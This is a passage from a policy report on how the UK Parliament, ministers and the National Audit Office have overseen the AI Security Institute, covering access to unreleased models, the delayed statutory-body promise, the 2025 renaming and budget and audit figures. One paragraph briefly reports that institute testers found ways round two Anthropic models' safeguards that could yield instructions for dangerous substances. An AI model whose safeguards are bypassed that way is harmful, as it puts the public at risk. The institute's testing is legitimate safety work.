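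It is harder to say which companies had broken a promise. Clifford counted nine developers, including Meta, that had promised access. *Safety first?*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the effects of AI on society, names only Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. A developer that had not finished its next model also could not yet have refused to hand it over. The government would not publish the access agreements or say how far it had got in negotiating them, so MPs could not tell a refusal from a delay.

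The institute published its first test results on 20 May. It had tested five models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, for their abilities in cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology and for the strength of their safeguards. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that the models came from "major labs" but that nobody outside knew which ones, or whether the institute had had the latest versions. All five were already available to the public, so the results did not help answer Clark's question about unreleased models.

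### What the committee recommended

Sunak called a general election on 22 May. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed its final report the next day and published it on 28 May, addressing it to whoever formed the next government. In a committee press notice, Clark called it the last substantive report of that Parliament.

One of the eight chapters in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) is about the institute. The MPs were impressed by its hires from Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. They recommended that the next government keep giving it the freedom to recruit the talent it needed. They also thought the institute, although not a regulator, had "undeniably played a decisive role" in shaping how Britain regulated AI.

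The committee wrote that if the institute could not get access to unreleased models, this would undermine its mission and its ability to increase public trust. The committee had to put this conditionally because it had little to go on beyond the Politico story and Donelan's refusal to answer. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the magazine asked DSIT whether it had tested all the models it had been promised, and that DSIT did not respond.

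The committee therefore asked the government to supply the facts in its formal reply:

- which models the institute had tested before release, how it had tested them and what, in summary, it had found;
- whether developers had changed their models as a result, and whether any had declined to;
- which models the institute had been unable to get, and why;
- the name of any developer that had refused access, with its justification.

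These recommendations put Clark's two questions from April in a more demanding form. Donelan could respond to him at the despatch box in four sentences, but the government has to answer a committee's recommendations in writing, so anyone can compare the answer with the request.

The committee also wanted ministers to lay a review of the government's approach to regulating AI before Parliament every quarter. Ministers would first say what would make them legislate, such as models passing a certain level of performance or computing power, and then report in each review whether that had happened. The institute's findings would presumably have fed into these reviews, but the reviews were not meant to cover its own conduct.

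In its chapter on the institute, the committee asked for a single set of disclosures but not for regular reports. It was stricter with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a team of about 70 people that builds AI tools for the civil service. It wanted the team to publish an action plan and ministers to report to Parliament on its progress every year. It is odd that the MPs did not ask the same of the institute, which had more money and did more secretive work. They may have thought the institute's own progress reports were enough, although the institute chooses what to include in them.

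### The government's reply

The new Labour government's reply appeared on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report and well past the two-month target, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) records. The election explains some of the delay. By then, Clark had left Parliament and the committee had a new chair.

The reply dealt with all 62 of the committee's recommendations. According to the lawyer Tom Whittaker's summary, *Governance of AI*, the government answered the request about access by saying that the institute was working with several developers, but that many of the details were commercially sensitive and could not be published. A second law firm's summary, Wiggin's *Governance of AI*, adds that the institute was still working to secure access agreements for testing before and after release. Clifford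 had said in November 2023 that the government was negotiating such agreements, and fourteen months later it was apparently still negotiating at least some of them. The government also announced that it would legislate to put the institute on a statutory footing, which the committee had not requested in its chapter on the institute.

Commercial secrecy has some justification here. If the institute reveals that it is testing a new model, competitors learn that a release is near. A company that expects ministers to name it publicly may also decide that it is safer not to cooperate, and the institute cannot compel it to. But the first reason applies only until the model is released. The committee had asked about tests that the institute had already carried out, and by January 2025 some of the models involved were presumably public. The five colour-coded models had been public all along. The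 secrecy was also inconsistent. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that officials had disclosed, two months earlier, the number of models tested and that one of them was OpenAI's. Mian had told the committee in 2023 that the government wanted to do "as much of this as possible out in the open".

Ministers kept the same position for another year. In January 2026 an MP pointed out that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to its Gemini 3 model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their models. Narayan answered that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models it tests. But on 8 July 2026 he told Parliament in evidence that the institute had received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment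 Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). That answers part of the committee's request, two years late, but doesn't cover Meta or xAI, or whether any developer had refused to make a change. By September MPs were again asking whether a company had withheld a model.

Nothing suggests that the 2024 report led to Narayan's disclosure. By then the government was defending voluntary testing against calls for a law, and had its own reasons to show that companies were cooperating. The committee's more modest achievement was to turn a news story into a formal question and make a government that had not been in office at the time put its refusal in writing, though it could not make that government give a better answer.

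Clark's committee could also have requested, in confidence, a list of the models tested and the companies that had refused. MPs could not have told the public what was in it, but they would have known whether the voluntary system worked. The election ended the committee within days of its report, before it could try this, but its successor had enough time to do so.

### The committee under Chi Onwurah

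Onwurah, a Labour MP who worked in technology for 20 years, including six at Ofcom, became chair in September 2024. The committee does not appear to have held an evidence session specifically on the institute between then and the abolition of DSIT in July 2026. The only known correspondence about the institute is two letters that Kyle, then the science secretary, sent to Onwurah in early 2025.

The first letter (Kyle, 2025), dated 29 January, enclosed the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review chaired by Bengio. The more important second letter, dated 24 February, was about the institute's new name. Kyle told Onwurah that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of DSIT were handling. He had instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, and had set up a team to study criminal uses of AI with the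 Home Office.

This was a change from what the committee had heard in 2023, when Clark asked Clifford whether unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk and Clifford said he thought it was. The institute's researchers had also shown the summit a model that gave less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class. Ministers were entitled to change the institute's priorities, and there is a decent case for having 200 people concentrate on the gravest dangers. But the committee heard of the change only after Kyle had announced it. He promised to keep both Houses up to date on the institute's work.

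The committee could also question the science secretary about the institute at general hearings, held roughly once a year. Kyle appeared in about December 2024. His successor, Liz Kendall, appeared on 3 December 2025 with Mian, who was by then the permanent secretary. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) shows that when Onwurah asked Kendall for her top three priorities, she chose economic growth, better public services, and a combination of children's safety online and skills for workers. Testing advanced AI was not among them. Mian had explained the institute's purpose to Clark's committee two years earlier, but none of the MPs at the 2025 hearing had been on that committee when it reported.

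Mian also told them that DSIT would be responsible for £58.5 billion of research spending over four years. The institute's budget is less than 0.5 per cent of the annual average. The committee has eleven MPs and must cover all of this, as well as online safety and the government's own computer systems, so it will not often examine the institute unless something goes wrong.

Kendall and Mian returned on 8 July 2026. Narayan gave his evidence on access the same day, but not at this hearing. Well over half of the 105 questions in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) were about research funding, universities and online safety. Onwurah followed up with a letter to both witnesses a week later. A published summary of the letter, the Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Secretary of State for Science and Technology* (2026), lists its subjects as a research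 council's altered minutes, the leadership of the Information Commissioner's Office, online advertising, the cost of a deal with drug companies, mobile phone theft and the 2G switch-off.

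## The promise to put the institute into law, 2024 to mid-2026

In January 2025 ministers promised the science committee that they would put the institute on a statutory footing. This grew out of an older Labour promise to regulate AI companies. The government meant to deliver both in one bill, although binding the companies and making the institute independent of ministers are separate changes.

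### From the manifesto to a "statutory body"

Labour's first promises were about regulating AI companies. In February 2024 Kyle, then in opposition, said that a Labour government would bring in a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information about their testing, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. The party published its manifesto on 13 June, as LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) reported that day. Computer Weekly quoted its main AI pledge, to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The pledge did not mention the institute.

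Labour won the election, and on 17 July the King read its plans for new laws. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected an AI bill, but the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Joe Jones of the International Association of Privacy Professionals later called this promise "somewhat more tentative" than the manifesto (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The government's background notes gave no details of the legislation either. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), welcomed the commitment but wanted a bill "as soon as is practicable".

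Kyle added the institute to the plan on 6 November 2024, at a Financial Times conference. He said the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", and that the bill would make such agreements legally binding on the leading developers. Although he was speaking to a business audience, he also made a clear promise that the institute would be independent of ministers. The bill would turn it into an arm's-length body with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to the newspaper's report, quoted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*.

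Accounts of the timetable differ. The Financial Times reported that Kyle would legislate within the next year and present the bill "in the current parliament", which can last until 2029. Tech Monitor wrote that he would present it in the current parliamentary session, which ended in the spring of 2026. He missed the two earlier deadlines, but the current parliament has not yet ended.

Outsiders at the time understood the bill to have two separate aims. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* listed them as making the companies' voluntary commitments binding and moving the institute to arm's length from government. It also warned that there was no consensus on which risks were most pressing, and that nobody knew how best to evaluate future systems. This uncertainty makes it hard to draft duties for companies, but it is much less of an obstacle to giving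 a research body a legal identity.

The government put its promise about the institute in writing on 10 January 2025, in its reply to the science committee. Ministers wrote that a statutory footing would strengthen the institute's role in "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers", a phrase Wiggin quoted in its summary. They dealt separately with binding requirements on companies, which they planned to consult on. The institute would therefore have gained a legal existence of its own, but ministers did not describe any power for it to compel a company to cooperate.

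Three days later the government published *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), a command paper presented to Parliament with a foreword signed by Keir Starmer, then prime minister. It responded to a plan that Clifford had written on how Britain could profit from AI. Clifford, who sat on the institute's advisory board, had recommended that ministers continue to support the institute and expand its research. Ministers agreed, and added that the government "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body". They promised to consult on the legislation and gave "Spring 2025" as the date.

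"Statutory body" can mean several things, and people who wanted a stronger institute interpreted it broadly. ControlAI, a campaign group, cited the sentence to support its proposal to make the institute "an independent AI regulator" that could enforce safety standards but would still come under DSIT. Ministers had promised much less. They did not repeat Kyle's word "independence" in the response to Clifford's plan, and neither Wiggin's nor Whittaker's summary of the reply to the committee mentions it. It is therefore unclear whether the November policy of making the institute an arm's-length body still stood in January.

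By 3 February the wording had become vaguer. In a written statement about cyber security, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), ministers repeated that they would place binding requirements on a handful of companies. They said the same legislation would "strengthen the role of the AI Safety Institute", but did not mention a statutory body. They could still have meant one, since a role set out in an Act is arguably stronger.

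### The renaming of February 2025

Kyle announced the institute's new name in Munich on 14 February, 32 days after the government had said it intended to make the institute a statutory body. The Commons was in recess until 24 February, so he told MPs on their first day back. He did so in a written statement, which gives MPs no chance to question a minister on the spot. Neither the statement nor his letter to Onwurah of the same date mentioned legislation.

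Kyle made the decision himself. He wrote "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute" in the written statement and "I have therefore instructed the Institute" in his letter. He did not need Parliament's consent for the new name, the new crime team or the narrower focus, which left out bias and freedom of speech, because a secretary of state may name, organise and direct part of the department as he sees fit. He would have needed an Act only to carry out the January promise or to give the institute powers over companies.

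If Parliament had created the institute by an Act, Kyle could not have changed its name by announcing it in Munich. He would have had to amend the Act, or make regulations if the Act allowed that. Labour's large majority would almost certainly have approved the change, but he would have had to defend it to MPs before it took effect. Whether an Act would have prevented the change of focus depends on its wording. An Act that listed bias among the institute's duties would have stopped him from dropping the subject, but one that only told the institute to study the risks of advanced AI probably wouldn't have, because ministers often guide the priorities of statutory bodies.

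Kyle defended the new name by saying that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", in a statement quoted in Mark Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. Hogarth agreed, saying the institute had focused on security from the start. Kyle told Parliament that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He told Onwurah that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He also warned of dangers from the models themselves and from people misusing them, so the institute kept the part of "safety" that concerns losing control of AI.

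Most of this is fair, but "always" is an exaggeration. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Sunak promised in 2023 an institute that would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" through to the most extreme. Kyle may have meant that bias had never taken up much of the researchers' time, in which case dropping it would have changed little in practice. But bias had been part of the institute's public purpose, and he removed it without asking anyone outside government.

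The Ada Lovelace Institute objected to the narrower scope. Its associate director, Michael Birtwistle, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut out any attention to bias. He argued that people also needed to understand AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment, and that ministers had earlier committed to tackling such risks through the institute. He pointed out that Bengio's International AI Safety Report found that AI systems can amplify social and political biases. Kyle cited the same report to Parliament ten days later, but for its warning about models acting without human control.

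Kyle replied that DSIT was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and through its work on adopting AI responsibly. These programmes are useful, but as he described them, neither tests the most advanced models for bias, which the institute was well placed to do. The institute's researchers still study other subjects, such as how chatbots can shift political opinions, so Birtwistle's wider fear that it might now concentrate exclusively on national security has proved too pessimistic.

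The AI Now Institute is an American research group that studies the power of the technology industry. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate the use of AI in defence. However, she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve systems before they were ready, and said that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". There was some basis for her concern about partnerships, because the government announced the institute's new name together with a partnership with Anthropic, as Computer Weekly reported.

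Putting the institute into law would address Birtwistle's complaint more than Khlaaf's. Parliament could write a broad remit into an Act, which a minister would find harder to narrow. But even an institute fully independent of ministers could grow too close to the companies, because it depends on their goodwill for access.

Others saw the new name as a gesture towards Washington. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes a shift away from safety to match the priorities of the new American government. In the week of the renaming, Britain and the United States both refused to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. Kyle may well have guessed what the Americans would like, but he was not copying them, since they took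 "safety" out of their own institute's name four months after he did, in June.

### Ministers stop mentioning the bill

The consultation due in the spring of 2025 did not appear. On 31 March, in reply to an MP's question about giving the institute regulatory powers, Feryal Clark wrote that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful AI systems. The government still meant to legislate, though an ambition is a weaker commitment than an intention.

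By July there was no sign of one. On 18 July, Clark told an MP that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, citing the AI Opportunities Action Plan. She opened with a line about the "defining opportunity of our generation" from Starmer's foreword to the government's response to the plan, but did not mention the promise in that response to make the institute a statutory body.

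Baroness Lloyd took the same position in her October answer to a peer, and listed laws that already apply to AI, including those on data protection, competition and equality. She added that the government was "committed to ensuring the UK is prepared for the changes AI will bring", which may or may not mean a bill.

These questions were about powers over companies, which ministers had never clearly promised the institute, but Clark and Lloyd did not say so. Nor did they say whether the government still planned to give the institute a statutory footing or had dropped the idea. They gave the MP and the peer general statements about regulation, which did not make clear whether the January promise still stood.

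MPs had a better chance to press the point on 10 December 2025, in a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. Kendall, by then science secretary, had appeared before the science committee a week earlier. Onwurah said in the debate that Kendall had promised to legislate where there was a need but "did not commit to an AI Bill". Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman, understood Kendall to have suggested that there would be no general AI law in this Parliament.

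The speakers in Westminster Brief's transcript of the debate wanted different things from a law. Iqbal Mohamed, who opened it, complained that the institute relied on "companies' good will". Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked for compulsory evaluations of the most advanced models before release and for a timetable for the bill. Shockat Adam argued that the change from safety to security risked creating a false sense of security, and called for "a strengthened statutory remit" and independent oversight. Victoria Collins, for the Liberal Democrats, thought the renaming had undermined the importance of both safety and security.

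Narayan, answering for the government, praised the institute. He said he would keep Parliament informed about the timing of "any consultation", though by then the consultation was more than six months late. On the bill, he said that "The Government do not speculate on legislation". This was an odd answer, because the government had already announced the bill, described it and given a date for it. Ministers often use this formula to avoid announcing a bill early, which is usually reasonable.

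### Reasons for the delay

Narayan defended the government's approach more fully to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, on 25 February 2026. In the committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like the internet than a medicine. He therefore thinks regulators should mostly enforce the law after a system's release, while the institute helps developers reduce the risks beforehand. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position".

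Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system that posed serious risks. He mentioned the conditions that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets for automated decisions, and acknowledged that regulators in many other areas check compliance only afterwards. He preferred to legislate for particular harms. Ministers had noticed, for instance, that some chatbots might fall outside the Online Safety Act, and had asked Parliament for powers to bring them under it.

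There is a sensible argument for regulating AI sector by sector. The same model can write a school essay or screen job applicants, and an equality regulator understands screening better than a team of AI researchers would. Narrow measures can also pass quickly. But the argument is weaker for dangers that can arise in any sector, such as a model that helps people make weapons, because regulators who act after release may be too late.

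This argument is also about regulating companies, and it gives no reason for leaving the institute without an Act. Ministers could have accepted it in full and still given the institute a legal identity, duties and a right to publish. None of the answers from July 2025 onwards explains why they did not. Most likely, the institute's status was tied to the rules for companies in a single bill, and the bill stalled. Ministers could still have put some distance between themselves and the institute by making it an executive agency, which they could have done without asking Parliament.

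People outside government offered political explanations for the delay. Anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian in February 2025 that ministers would hold the bill back until at least the summer to please Donald Trump's administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) attributes the delay to hesitation between the European Union's binding rules and the lighter American approach. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, attributes the difficulty to the government's wanting economic growth and better public services from AI while also trying to reduce its risks.

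These accounts are fairly consistent. Britain wanted American investment and good relations with Washington, and most of the companies it had promised to regulate were American. Ministers never confirmed that this was why they waited, so the explanation is plausible but rests partly on unnamed sources. It explains the delay in 2025 better than the silence in 2026, because by then the Trump administration was restricting AI models itself. The Conservatives did not want rules like the EU's, but they argued that the uncertainty was also harmful. Spencer said in the December debate that it was undermining business confidence and discouraging investment.

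### The last answers before July 2026

The next King's Speech came on 13 May 2026. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) contains no AI bill, does not mention the institute and does not repeat the cautious promise of 2024. The government's background notes mentioned AI mainly in connection with the Regulating for Growth Bill. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains that this bill would let companies try out new products, including AI, in real settings under controlled conditions.

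A week later MPs asked Narayan about it during science questions in the Commons. When one called the voluntary commitments insufficient, he answered that mandatory rules already applied to AI, with "some voluntary requirements on top of that". Dodds pointed out that the institute's work had not prevented Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan said that many of those images were already illegal and that the government had "ongoing conversations on further policy".

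The Liberal Democrat spokesperson then asked where the AI bill was. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan replied that the government had a very clear strategy, the AI Opportunities Action Plan, and had delivered 75 per cent of it. He did not mention the bill or the statutory body that ministers had promised when they accepted the plan.

The institute tested two new Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release. On 16 June a peer told the House of Lords that the institute had found ways round the models' safeguards, including some that might let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer asked whether the government would now give the institute statutory power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister confirmed the tests and said that officials had advised companies on protecting themselves. She then said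 that sector regulators were "best placed to know what those risks are", according to the Lords proceedings.

That answer is hard to reconcile with what Narayan had told Chakrabarti in February. If most regulators check compliance only after release, none of them could have stopped Anthropic from launching the models, however well they understood the risks. Britain had a respected institute that could find the problem, but it had no power to act on the findings. The American government did have legal powers. Another peer said it had used them days earlier to give Anthropic less than 90 minutes to withdraw both models from everyone who was not a US citizen.

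Like most of the questions since March 2025, this exchange was about powers over companies. Hardly anyone in Parliament asked ministers what had become of the institute's independence, and ministers neither raised it themselves nor formally withdrew the promise. That summer, while Labour was changing its leader, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* by Oli Ritchie urged a Burnham government to carry out the 2024 manifesto pledge. Ritchie thought the pledge had been sensible at the time but had relied heavily on hypothetical abilities, which AI systems had since acquired. Burnham became prime minister in July with no AI bill before Parliament. He moved the institute to the Cabinet Office by ministerial decision, which was also how it had been renamed.

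## What public auditors can examine and what they have examined, 2023 to 2026

The NAO can investigate the institute without an AI bill. The institute is a directorate of a government department, and Parliament long ago gave the NAO the right to examine every department's spending. Gareth Davies, who leads the NAO as Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons, so ministers cannot tell him what to investigate.

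### Accounts and value for money

The National Audit Office's *Audit Insights* (2026) describes two separate jobs. One is to audit the accounts of departments and other public bodies. Davies does this every year under the Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000, and he cannot choose which departments to audit. He certifies whether a department's accounts give a true and fair view of its finances, and whether it spent the money as Parliament intended.

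Davies has much more freedom in his other job, which is to carry out what the NAO calls value-for-money studies. Under the National Audit Act 1983, he may examine how economically, efficiently and effectively a department has used its resources. For the institute, economy would mean paying no more than necessary for computing power, efficiency would mean getting plenty of useful testing from its staff, and effectiveness would mean that the tests made people safer. Davies must consider the Public Accounts Committee's suggestions for studies, but he can reject them.

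The National Audit Act 1983 entitles the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office (NAO), to see any document he reasonably needs from the institute's parent department, and to have officials explain it. Select committees can also demand papers, but may need a vote of the whole House to get them. Because the institute is so secretive, this right of access is probably the NAO's greatest advantage over MPs.

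The main restriction on Davies is that he may not question the merits of a department's policy objectives. He could report that companies handed over their models too late for proper testing, but not that ministers should have made testing compulsory. The distinction is not always clear. He would stay within the rule if he reported that most of the late models came from companies that had promised early access, but readers would draw their own conclusions about voluntary agreements.

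The NAO asks the department to agree the facts before it publishes a study, so the accounting officer can't easily dispute the figures afterwards. The Public Accounts Committee, which an opposition MP chairs by convention, may then question the accounting officer and publish its own report. The government replies in a Treasury Minute, normally within two months. It must say whether it accepts each recommendation and when it expects to carry it out, and the Treasury later publishes progress reports on the unfinished ones. No such process applied to the science committee's 2024 report, so the government did not have to return to the subject after its late and incomplete reply.

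### The institute's budget

DSIT does not appear to have published a complete record of what the institute has cost since 2023. The available figures come from several documents and do not all cover the same thing.

| Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | From April 2023 | Initial funding for the Taskforce, whose work then included spreading the use of AI |
| No figure given | 2024–25 | The year whose funding ministers promised to repeat annually for the rest of the decade |
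| £66 million | 2025–26 | DSIT's allocation to the institute from its research budget |
| £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Four years at £60 million |
| £360 million | Not stated | The total government backing that The New York Times reported in May 2026 |

In its 2023 command paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cited the Taskforce's £100 million as proof that Britain was spending more on AI safety than any other country. This somewhat overstated the safety spending, because the Taskforce was also meant to help the country adopt AI. The paper gives no amount for 2024–25, so MPs cannot use it to check whether ministers kept their promise to maintain funding that year.

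The figures are clearer from 2025–26, when DSIT allocated the institute £66 million. In October 2025, DSIT (2025) published research budgets for the following four years, which give the institute £60 million a year, a cut of 9 per cent before inflation. According to a footnote, the money is for "planned activity to maintain current operations". DSIT's total research budget was to grow in real terms over the same period.

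Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported in June 2025 that the £240 million was part of £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. This is rather odd, because ministers had accepted the plan's recommendation to expand the institute's research. They may have expected to find extra money elsewhere. DSIT warned that its figures might not match final spending, because it intended to move money between years and programmes.

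The AI Security Institute still advertised "£66m in funding per financial year" on its website after de Zoete became director. The same page still described the institute as part of DSIT, so the funding figure may also have been out of date.

The total of £360 million is the hardest to explain. It comes from a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, which gives no breakdown. The official allocations from 2025 to 2030 add up to £306 million, which would leave £54 million for the first two years. Adding the Taskforce's whole £100 million instead gives £406 million. The reporters may have left out money that DSIT spent on adopting AI, or used a figure for a different period. The total also equals six years at £60 million. Until somebody publishes the calculation, £360 million is not a reliable figure for the institute's cost.

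Some of the institute's costs are probably missing from all of these figures. It has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, which other researchers also use. Another part of DSIT handled buildings, legal advice and personnel for the whole department. An auditor would have to work out the institute's share of these costs before judging whether the institute was cheap or expensive.

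### How the institute disappears in a department's accounts

Auditors cannot check every payment, so they decide in advance how large an error would have to be to matter to someone relying on the accounts. They call this threshold materiality. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) includes the threshold that Davies used and how he arrived at it:

- DSIT and the bodies it funded had gross operating spending of £16,038 million.
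- Davies set materiality at about 1.5 per cent of that, or £240 million.
- The institute's allocation for the year was £66 million, which is 0.4 per cent of the spending and just over a quarter of the threshold.

If DSIT had left the institute out of its accounts altogether, that error alone would not have been large enough to prevent a clean audit opinion. The threshold for one year's accounts happens to equal the total DSIT planned to give the institute over the four years to 2030.

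Davies planned his checks around a lower figure than this, 75 per cent of the threshold, in case several smaller errors added up to a large one. He also agreed to tell DSIT's audit committee about any uncorrected error above £1 million, and those he reported increased the department's net spending by only £2.651 million in total. Some errors matter whatever their size, such as mistakes in the note on a department's dealings with the people who run it. An undisclosed contract between DSIT and a senior manager's own company could be material even if it was worth little.

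Davies signed a clean opinion on DSIT's accounts on 10 July 2026, shortly before the government abolished the department, and had no observations to add. Parliament could conclude that the accounts were free of material error and that DSIT had kept within the spending limits MPs had approved. The audit covered the core department, which included the institute, so his staff may well have looked at some of the institute's payments. But they were checking whether DSIT had recorded the money properly and had authority to spend it, not whether the institute's tests were useful.

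The National Audit Office's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2024-25* highlights two areas of risk from the previous year's audit, which were £9.2 billion in grants from UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, and the valuation of a pension scheme. Neither was specific to the AI Security Institute.

In the annual report, DSIT's permanent secretary, Emran Mian, wrote that the institute was the leading government organisation of its kind in the world, had tested more than 30 advanced models and had secured access agreements with the major developers. Davies had to read these claims and report any serious conflict with the accounts or with what he had learned during the audit. He found none, but he gave no assurance that the claims were true.

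The volume contains little else to help MPs judge the institute. DSIT used a single indicator for its objective of making technology safe and trusted, the percentage of adults who had recently come across potentially harmful material online. The institute could do its job very well without changing that percentage. None of the ten main risks on DSIT's register at the end of the year was about dangerous AI models or companies refusing to share them.

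DSIT's spending chart shows separate figures for the Information Commissioner's Office (£11 million) and a company that provides shared office services (£10 million). It shows none for the institute, whose budget was about six times as large as either, because the institute was a directorate of DSIT rather than a separate body. If the institute had its own accounts and Davies applied the same 1.5 per cent to them, the materiality threshold would be about £1 million.

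Separate accounts would bring paperwork that the institute has so far mostly avoided and that its researchers would probably not welcome. The NAO reported in June 2025 that some of the government's accountability rules do not suit small organisations with few staff to deal with them.

The same work can also move from one department's accounts to another's. When a cyber security team moved from the Cabinet Office to DSIT in June 2025, DSIT did not revise its earlier accounts because the £10 million involved was "clearly immaterial". The institute has since left DSIT for what a minister called the "Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet", Computer Weekly reported in July 2026. Its spending will therefore now appear in a different set of accounts.

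### The NAO's work on AI

The NAO does not appear to have carried out a value-for-money study of the institute between 2023 and 2026. Its work on AI in that period was mainly about how public bodies use the technology.

The National Audit Office published its most important report on AI, *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, in March 2024, four months after the institute opened. The auditors surveyed government bodies. Of the 87 that replied, 37 per cent had put AI to use, typically in one or two ways each, and 70 per cent considered a shortage of skills a barrier. The auditors also criticised the government for failing to decide whether DSIT or the Cabinet Office was in overall charge of bringing AI into public services. Because the study was about public services, it did not examine the institute's tests of companies' models. It also did not cover the regulation of AI in the wider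 economy.

In 2025, the Public Accounts Committee followed up with its own report on the government's use of AI. MPs searching for "artificial intelligence" would find that auditors and the committee had both examined the subject, and might wrongly assume that they had examined the institute too.

In December 2025, the National Audit Office (NAO) published a guide to DSIT for MPs, *Overview Department for Science, Innovation & Technology 2024-25*. The guide's organisation chart includes the institute. Guides like this summarise a department's finances and the NAO's existing findings. They are useful to a committee preparing for a hearing, but much less thorough than a value-for-money study.

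The plans that the National Audit Office (NAO) announced in August 2026 do not mention the institute either. *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026) covers auditing public services that use AI and using AI in the NAO's own work. For 2026–27, the NAO planned to identify risks in major government programmes with a large AI element, which might conceivably include the institute.

The obvious explanation is the small amount of money involved. The National Audit Office put the financial benefit of its work in 2024 at £5.3 billion, about £53 for every pound it cost to run. If auditors found that the institute was wasting a tenth of its budget, they would save only about £6 million a year. DSIT underspent its 2025–26 budget by £862.5 million, thirteen times the institute's allocation.

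But size cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2024 report examined the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which expected to need £101 million over five years, about a third of what the institute is due to receive between 2025 and 2030. The auditors included the incubator because it mattered to a larger question about public services. They could include the institute for a similar reason, perhaps in a study of how well the government prepares for threats from new technology. Waiting at first was also sensible, because the institute was still recruiting in 2024. By late 2026 it was three years old and had a record to examine.

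### What a value-for-money study could measure

Recruitment would be a good place for auditors to start. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The Indian Express reported that many had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. Some called their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests they might not stay long. Auditors could find out how many candidates turn down an offer, how long researchers stay and where they go next, and compare the results with other departments' efforts to hire technical staff. The institute might compare very well, and other departments could learn from it.

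Computing would be harder to assess. Priority access to a public supercomputer helps researchers only if the machine is ready when they need it and suits their work. DSIT's AI group spent £21.3 million less than its capital budget in 2025–26 because of a supercomputer project. An auditor might ask whether the institute received the computing power it expected, and whether it bought any from private suppliers in the meantime.

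The number of models tested is a poor measure of the institute's performance, although it is easy to count. A quick check of a familiar chatbot and a month spent trying to break a new model's safeguards would each count as one. The institute could also raise the number by testing more models less thoroughly. Budget per model would be an even worse measure, because the budget also pays for research, grants and advice to ministers. A better measure might be how long researchers had with each model before its release, and whether they completed the tests they had planned. In April 2026 the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, which suggests that it can work quickly when it has access.

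The most valuable part of a study would be tracing what happened after the institute reported its findings. Auditors could choose twenty serious faults that the institute had reported to developers, then find out when each company replied, whether it changed the model and whether anyone tested the change. They could do the same with warnings to government departments. A sample like this would help show whether it was unusual for Anthropic to release Mythos and Fable despite the weaknesses the institute had found.

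Even so, auditors could not put a reliable value on the institute's work. Its greatest success might be preventing a terrorist attack, but nobody would know whether it had done so. There are also few similar organisations to compare it with. The American equivalent was due to receive only about $10 million in 2026, so a cost comparison would have to allow for very different amounts of work.

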